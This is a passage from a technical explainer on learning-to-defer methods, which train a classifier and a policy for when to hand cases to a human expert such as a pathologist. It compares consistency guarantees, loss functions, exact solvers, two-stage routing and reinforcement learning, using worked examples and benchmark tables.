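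The combined loss has its minimum at the same q and the same model probabilities for both kinds of image, so any rounding rule that uses only those numbers must make the wrong decision on one kind of image. Those numbers don't include how often volunteers give each answer, which can matter when there are three or more classes but not when there are two. The value-of-information design of Wilder and colleagues estimates these frequencies with a separate model of the human.

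So the combined loss is not consistent in general either, which agrees with the proof by Verma and colleagues for the version with several people.

Wilder and colleagues need a rounding rule and a search over cost weightings to get from the loss to good decisions, and the complaint about heuristics is fair to that extent. But the rival methods also need adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag say that α has a sizable influence on performance, and they recommend searching over both α and the deferral cut-off, although the loss is no longer consistent when α is changed. Mozannar and colleagues add a classifier term to RealizableSurrogate, and the resulting loss is no longer realizable-consistent. For both methods, the version with the guarantee does not always work best.

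### What a guarantee is worth for a limited model

Consistency describes the minimum over all possible functions, so its guarantee is strongest in a setting where joint training has no advantage over fixed training. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that consistency may not mean much for a restricted kind of model, and say it isn't immediately clear whether consistency or realizable consistency matters more in practice. Realizable consistency may be more useful with small models, but it applies only when the human and model together can avoid all errors, which few medical tasks allow.

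Charusaie and colleagues bound how much joint training can lower the error rate compared with fixed training. They measure the size of a family of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Let d be this number for the classifier and r for the policy. They show that, for some data and some human, the gain is at least 1/(d + 1). If the families are chosen well, it is never more than r/d. A linear classifier with 30 features has d = 31, so the gain can be at least 3 percentage points. For well-chosen families with d = 1,000 and r = 10, the largest possible gain is between 0.1 and 1 point. These bounds apply to ideal training with unlimited data, so they don't predict the gain on any particular dataset.

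The combined loss is realizable-consistent with a cut-off of 0.5, by the same scaling argument as for the averaged loss. But both losses are non-convex when the model and policy train together, so gradient descent may never reach the minimum the guarantee applies to.

Mozannar and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid. They prove that when some linear classifier and linear policy together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, as most computer scientists believe.

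The proof uses a human who always answers "no", so the system can say "yes" only if the policy keeps the case and the classifier says "yes". Finding the right policy and classifier then means finding two straight boundaries that must both be satisfied, a problem that earlier researchers had proved to be hard. Minimising a convex loss that was realizable-consistent for linear models would solve this problem efficiently. A realizable-consistent loss for linear models therefore has to be non-convex, whether or not it uses soft weights. The worst case may be rare, since gradient descent on RealizableSurrogate reached zero training error in the paper's experiments on realizable data.

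Later theory tries to make consistency more useful for real models. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, prove bounds that apply to a particular family of functions and to training that stops short of the minimum. Their losses include that of Mozannar and Sontag as a special case. For that loss with one human, if the family is rich enough to reach the lowest possible surrogate loss, the bound is

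excess real loss ≤ 2√2 × √(excess surrogate loss)

where "excess" means the distance above the lowest possible value. To guarantee that the system's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best, training has to bring the surrogate loss to within about 0.0003 of its minimum. For smaller families, the bound contains extra terms that more training cannot remove.

Mao and colleagues point out that a bound of this kind implies consistency. The averaged loss with log loss is not consistent, so it can't have such a bound covering all possible functions. The same is true of the combined loss when there are three or more classes.

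## Can the decision be trained without softening it?

A soft query weight is needed only if gradients have to pass through the query decision during training. Other methods avoid this by treating asking as one more class to predict, choosing the decisions by sorting, solving the whole problem with an exact solver, or letting the system ask and learn from the results.

### Asking as one more class

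Mozannar and Sontag give a classifier for K labels one extra output, which stands for "ask the human". A softmax turns the K + 1 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and in use the system takes the option with the highest score. With p_y for the probability of the true label and p_ask for the probability of asking, the loss on one case is

−ln p_y − [human is right] · ln p_ask

The bracket is 1 if the logged human answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary classifier's loss has only the first term, so an engineer needs to change only the last layer and the loss. No step blends the human's answer with the model's, and the loss is convex in the scores.

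The best outputs are easy to find. Let η_y be the true probability of label y among cases with the same features, and let a be the probability that the human is right on them. The average loss is then

−Σ η_y ln p_y − a ln p_ask

The weights in this sum add up to 1 + a, and a weighted sum of this kind is lowest when each probability is proportional to its weight. The optimum is therefore

p_y = η_y / (1 + a) and p_ask = a / (1 + a)

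The asking output is largest exactly when a is at least as large as every η_y, which is the ideal rule. For the earlier slides, where the model can only guess and the pathologist is right 65% of the time, each diagnosis gets 0.5/1.65 = 0.30 and asking gets 0.65/1.65 = 0.39, so the system asks. The combined-prediction loss needed a special cut-off to reach the same decision.

The loss depends only on whether the human was right, not on which label they chose, so missing human answers are easier to fill in. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR10H, which has about fifty answers from online workers for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. They trained on half of these photographs and on 50,000 others that had no human answers. They filled in the missing answers using a separate network, trained on the CIFAR10H half to predict when a worker would be wrong. The simulated human drew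 one of the workers' real answers at random and was right 95.22% of the time.

| Method | Team accuracy | Share the model answers | Model's accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K + 1 classes, missing answers filled in | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% |
| K + 1 classes, fine-tuned on the human answers | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Comparing the confidences of two separate models | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

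The last method is a form of fixed training. One model predicts the label, another predicts whether the human will be right, and the more confident of the two determines who answers. This method did slightly worse than the human would have done alone. But the best method sent 48% of the photographs to the human, compared with 21% for this one. If each query carried a penalty of more than about 0.04, this method would rank above the best one. Neither was tuned for such a penalty, so the table compares their accuracy when queries carry none.

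The advantage was larger with little data. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training photographs and a simulated human who knew five of the ten classes, the K + 1 method reached 70.12%, while the comparison of confidences reached 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two.

### Calibration and underfitting

A hospital that pays for each query, or that wants to explain a referral, needs an estimate of how likely the pathologist is to be right. The optimum above suggests one, because p_ask = a/(1 + a) can be rearranged to

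a = p_ask / (1 − p_ask)

The formula gives a probability greater than 1 when p_ask is above one half. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that this happened for 39.4% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs when their simulated human was right 75% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. Even after they capped the estimates at 1, the human's predicted and actual accuracy differed by 7.58 percentage points on average.

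Verma and Nalisnick's alternative replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. Each label's classifier is trained to output yes when that label is correct. The asking classifier is trained to output yes when the human is right, so its sigmoid output directly estimates a and can't exceed 1. The average gap fell to 3.01 points. They prove that this loss is also consistent, and they report accuracy comparable to or better than the softmax version's on hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions.

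The softmax version was trained with α left at 1 to keep its guarantee, which may have lowered its accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues tuned α in a later benchmark, and the one-vs-all loss still did better on nine of twelve tasks, tied on two and did worse on one, mostly by small margins.

The drawback of the one-vs-all loss is a weaker link between the classifier and the human, because the terms that train the label classifiers don't depend on the human's answer. If the asking classifier shared no layers with the others, the method would amount to training two separate models and comparing their confidences. Any specialisation therefore has to come through the shared layers. The outputs for the labels also no longer add up to 1, so they don't form a full set of class probabilities.

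Losses with extra classes for deferral can also underfit despite their guarantees, according to recent work described in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. One possible reason is that the optimal probabilities can be very close together. Suppose eight people are available, each right 95% of the time, and the label of a slide is certain. The weights add up to 1 + 8 × 0.95 = 8.6, so the optimal probability is only 0.116 for the true label and 0.110 for each person. The classifier should answer, but its advantage over each person is less than 0.006, so a small fitting error can reverse the order. With only one such person, the two values are 0.51 and 0.49.

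The same paper studies systems that can buy extra information for an expert, and it identifies a problem when each training record shows the results for only some of the sources. The usual correction gives the observed records more weight, doubling their weight if a source appears in half of all records. Suppose an expert never errs with a certain source and the fees come to 0.2, so the true cost is always 0.2. With 100 records, half of them observed on average, and a cost bound of 1.3 in the loss, the paper's formula gives the estimated cost a standard deviation of 0.11. All of that noise comes from chance variation in how many records include the source. The filled-in answers on CIFAR10H avoid this noise but can introduce other errors.

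### Sorting the cases and retraining in turn

Okati and colleagues keep every decision strict during training by applying their threshold rule to the logged cases. A program can do this by sorting, so it never needs a derivative of the decision. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model on all cases.
2. Compute the model's loss minus the human's loss for each case and sort the cases by this difference.
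3. Give the human the cases with the largest positive differences, up to the budget.
4. Train the model further on the cases it keeps.
5. Repeat from step 2, then fit a separate policy network for new cases.

In practice, the program sorts within each small batch of training cases, which avoids a pass over the whole dataset before every update.

To illustrate one round with five slides, suppose pathologists grade tumours from 1 to 10, the loss is squared error, and the model is so limited that it gives every slide the same grade. Its best grade is the average of the true grades it has to fit. The human may take two of the five slides.

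| Slide | True grade | Human's loss | Model's loss at grade 4 | Difference | Model's loss at grade 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 1 | 36 | 35 | 49 | 48 |

When trained on all five slides, the model outputs 4, and its average loss is 10. The largest differences are on E and A, so those slides go to the human, and the team's average loss drops to 1.4. The model then trains on B, C and D and outputs 3, which lowers the loss to 0.8. Sorting again selects E and A, so nothing changes further.

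Neither step can make the team worse on the training cases, because sorting picks the best decisions for the current model and retraining improves the model for the current decisions. Okati and colleagues prove that the team's loss falls every round if three conditions hold: the loss has bounded curvature in the model's parameters, each round starts from the previous round's parameters, and the step size is small enough for that curvature.

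However, steady improvement doesn't guarantee the best team. In the example, the human could take D and E instead. The model would then train on A, B and C and output 2, and the average loss would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. The method never finds this solution because the model appears to handle D perfectly as long as it outputs a grade near 4.

Okati and colleagues also give what they call a global guarantee. It requires a convex loss with curvature between Λ_min > 0 and Λ_max, a slope of at most H, and full convergence of the model in each round. With a budget b, the final loss is then within

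4H²Λ_max / (Λ_min² (1 − b)²)

of the best possible. The five slides meet these conditions, with both curvatures equal to 2, H = 18 and b = 0.4, and the formula gives 1,800. Since the untouched model had an average loss of only 10, the guarantee is useless here. It also doesn't shrink with more rounds or more data.

Their experiments used 24,783 tweets, labelled by workers as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 10,000 galaxy images with two classes. They compared the alternating method with full automation, two confidence-based methods and the K + 1 loss over a range of budgets. The alternating method achieved the lowest error across all budgets on each dataset. It did so with a budget of 80% for tweets and 60% for galaxies, so the best teams were allowed to use humans for most cases.

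Okati and colleagues did not test their method against Wilder and colleagues' system because, they explain, the 2020 paper did not give enough detail to implement it. There is therefore no direct comparison between strict alternation and the combined-prediction loss.

Other researchers have obtained less favourable results with the alternating method. Verma and Nalisnick followed the same set-up closely and report that their one-vs-all loss did better on both datasets. In the benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, the alternating method was among the weakest on most tasks. Those researchers point out that it was at a disadvantage because it expects an estimate of how likely a human is to give each answer. Okati and colleagues computed this estimate from several workers per case, but the benchmark supplied only one answer. With one answer, the sorting can count a lucky guess as skill.

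### Solving the strict problem exactly

The alternating method can stop at a poor solution because it improves the model and the policy one at a time. An exact solver optimizes them together. Mozannar and colleagues built one for linear classifiers and linear policies, although they had proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a good pair, even when an error-free pair exists.

In ordinary classification, linear programming can efficiently find a straight boundary that separates two classes perfectly, if one exists. Adding a human makes the search hard because the program must also determine which cases the boundary should cover. A second proof covers data on which the best pair makes only a few errors. It assumes a human who is always wrong, so asking never helps and the task reduces to fitting a single boundary to noisy labels, which earlier researchers had proved hard.

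Such proofs concern the worst case, and a good solver can still handle moderate problems. For each training case i, let r_i be 1 if the system asks, t_i be 1 if the model would be wrong, and e_i be 1 if the logged human answer is wrong. The team's number of errors is

Σ [ (1 − r_i) · t_i + r_i · e_i ]

The log supplies e_i, so the second term is linear in the unknowns, but the first term multiplies two unknowns. Because both are 0 or 1, the product equals t_i − r_i or 0, whichever is larger. The program therefore adds a variable φ_i, requires φ_i ≥ 0 and φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i, and minimises the sum of φ_i + r_i · e_i. Minimising this sum makes φ_i equal to the product.

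Further constraints tie r_i and t_i to the two boundaries. For example, if r_i is 1, the policy's score on case i must lie between a small positive margin and an upper limit, and if r_i is 0, the score must lie between the negatives of those two numbers. Without the margin, a policy that gave every case a score of zero would satisfy the constraints with any decisions. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for commercial solvers.

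The method uses two yes-or-no variables per training case, so the 127 slides from CAMELYON16 would need 254, and a dataset of 50,000 photographs would need 100,000. Mozannar and colleagues found that the number of training cases was the main limit on running time, and they recommend the method for small datasets where linear models are suitable. An engineer can also apply it to features from a large pretrained network.

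In the exact method, a single extra constraint caps the share of cases that go to the human, and another can require equal error rates for two groups of people. Both constraints hold exactly on the training data but may not hold on new cases.

On synthetic data with 1,000 training cases where no pair was perfect, the best possible test error was 7.5%. The integer program reached 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8%, and the K + 1 loss, the best of the older methods, 21.4%. The integer program probably missed the optimum because of overfitting, since the solver minimises errors only on the training cases. Mozannar and colleagues warn that users must choose the regularisation carefully.

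### RealizableSurrogate as a compromise

For larger datasets and neural networks, the same paper offers RealizableSurrogate. In the notation of the K + 1 loss, it is

−2 ln( p_y + [human is right] · p_ask )

The K + 1 loss adds the logarithms of two probabilities, while RealizableSurrogate adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the human is right on a slide, and the network gives asking a probability of 0.90 and the true label 0.05. The system would ask and get the right answer. RealizableSurrogate gives a loss of 0.10. The K + 1 loss is 3.10, and it reaches its minimum of 1.39 only when asking and the true label each have a probability of 0.50. Training with the K + 1 loss therefore keeps adjusting the network to fit a slide that the human already handles.

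RealizableSurrogate is a version of the combined-prediction loss, so it still softens the decision. Mozannar and colleagues went back to a soft decision after solving the strict problem exactly, because the exact method didn't scale. RealizableSurrogate's results therefore support using a well-designed soft loss, not strict training.

### Leaving the model fixed

Many organisations can't retrain the model, for example because they rent it from another company. Two-stage methods are built for this situation. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) defines them as methods that train the predictor and the experts in advance and learn only how to allocate cases. The model stays fixed while the allocation policy is trained with a loss designed for it.

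One such loss appears in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. The router, which plays the part of the query policy, has one output for each person or model that could answer. The loss is

Σ_j (C − cost_j) · (−ln p_j)

where cost_j is the error of option j on the case plus its fee, and C is an upper bound on the cost. Cheap options get large weights, so the router learns to prefer them. The fixed model needs no derivatives, because it enters the loss only through its cost.

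Suppose that on one type of slide the model is wrong 20% of the time and the pathologist 5%, and that asking the pathologist carries a fee of 0.1. Their average costs are then 0.20 and 0.15. Subtracting these from C = 1.1 gives weights of 0.90 and 0.95, so the best router gives the pathologist a probability of 0.514. This leads to the right decision, but the margin is narrow, as in the example with eight people, and the router needs enough data to learn it.

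Leaving the model fixed also prevents it from specializing in the cases humans find difficult. The benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues roughly indicates how much this hurts performance. The first two methods in the table train the classifier without regard to the human. One queries the human when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, and the other compares that confidence with a prediction of the human's accuracy.

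| Dataset | Classifier's confidence only | Comparing confidences | One-vs-all loss | Alternating method | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, error-free team possible | 88.2% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 87.0% | 97.9% |
| Synthetic, no error-free team | 79.7% | 83.6% | 83.9% | 77.0% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 92.4% |
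| ImageNet-16H, noisiest photographs | 75.6% | 74.3% | 73.2% | 65.5% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.3% |

Joint training with RealizableSurrogate had a clear advantage on the synthetic data, where all the models were linear and too simple for the task. On six of the nine tasks with real human answers, at least one of the two fixed methods did better than RealizableSurrogate. Most differences are too small to matter. For example, ImageNet-16H has about 240 test photographs per split, so one photograph changes the score by 0.4 percentage points. Mozannar and colleagues themselves recommend trying confidence comparison first.

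### Asking as an action

All the methods above assume that one question settles one case. A language-model agent that writes software or books a trip takes many steps, and at each one it may search, run a program, or ask the user a question. Its query policy is part of the model, because a question is just more text the model can produce.

Blending doesn't suit this setting, because a message to a person is either sent or not, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on the reply. Computing both losses at every step would require following both branches each time. With ten points at which the agent might ask, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, before counting different wordings of the question.

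Reinforcement learning needs only the histories the agent produces. The trainer lets the agent attempt a task several times, scores each attempt by its result minus a penalty for each question it asks, and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. This is the score-function estimator, with the average score as the baseline.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. An agent attempts the same task four times. It asks a question in two of the attempts and succeeds in both, then succeeds in one of the two where it doesn't ask. The scores are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 0, which average 0.7. Training subtracts this average from each score, so each attempt with a question gets +0.2, the lucky guess gets +0.3 and the failure gets −0.7. The two attempts without a question average −0.2, so training makes asking more likely overall, but it also rewards the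 lucky guess more than either question. Every step of an attempt gets the same number, even those unrelated to the question. Averaging out this noise takes many attempts.

CLEAT, the assistant that learns the value of its questions, reduces this problem by comparing attempts with and without a question from the same point in a conversation. But this training requires someone to answer the agent's questions. A log can supply a pathologist's diagnosis for a slide, but not a reply to a question the agent has just made up. Simulated users, as in CLEAT, can answer such questions, but a simulated user who is always available, patient and clear may teach an agent to ask more than real people would accept.

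Dang and colleagues treat asking as an action in a simpler setting, closer to classification. Cases arrive one at a time, and the people on duty change. The system chooses a label or an available person, then learns only whether that choice was right. It sometimes picks at random to keep checking neglected options. If it does this 10% of the time, with two diagnoses and two pathologists to choose from, it picks the leading option 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. The algorithm multiplies the feedback from the others by 40 to correct for how rarely they are chosen.

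Under the paper's assumptions, which include linear scores, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases. Halving the bound on the average extra loss per case therefore takes eight times as many cases, or four times as many if the scores meet a further condition. The set-up also assumes that the system quickly learns whether its own answers were right, but a hospital may discover a wrong diagnosis only months later.

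Neither CLEAT nor the algorithm by Dang and colleagues uses a continuous relaxation of the decision to ask. The nearest example for a sequence of decisions is *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, which uses the straight-through estimator but chooses among subnetworks instead of people. A relaxation needs the result of each option, which is far easier to get from a second network or a logged diagnosis than from a conversation.

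### What each method requires

The choice between these methods often depends on what data and control an organisation has. The table includes the soft losses for comparison.

| Method | Human answers for training | Differentiable model | What to retrain if the humans change | Workload limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged or combined soft loss | One logged answer per case | Yes | Model and policy | Query cost, or a new cut-off afterwards |
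| K + 1 classes, one-vs-all, RealizableSurrogate | Whether the human was right on each case | Yes | Model and policy together | New cut-off afterwards |
| Alternating method | The human's loss on each case, preferably from several answers | Yes | Model and policy, also for a new budget | Built into the sorting |
| Integer program | Whether the human was right on each case | No, but both parts must be linear | Solve the whole problem again | Exact on the training cases |
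| Two-stage methods | The cost of each person's answer on each case | Only the policy | Only the policy | New cut-off, or a solver that assigns cases |
| Reinforcement learning | A real or simulated person who can reply | Only the agent's choice probabilities | The agent, through further training | Penalty per question or a budget for the whole task |
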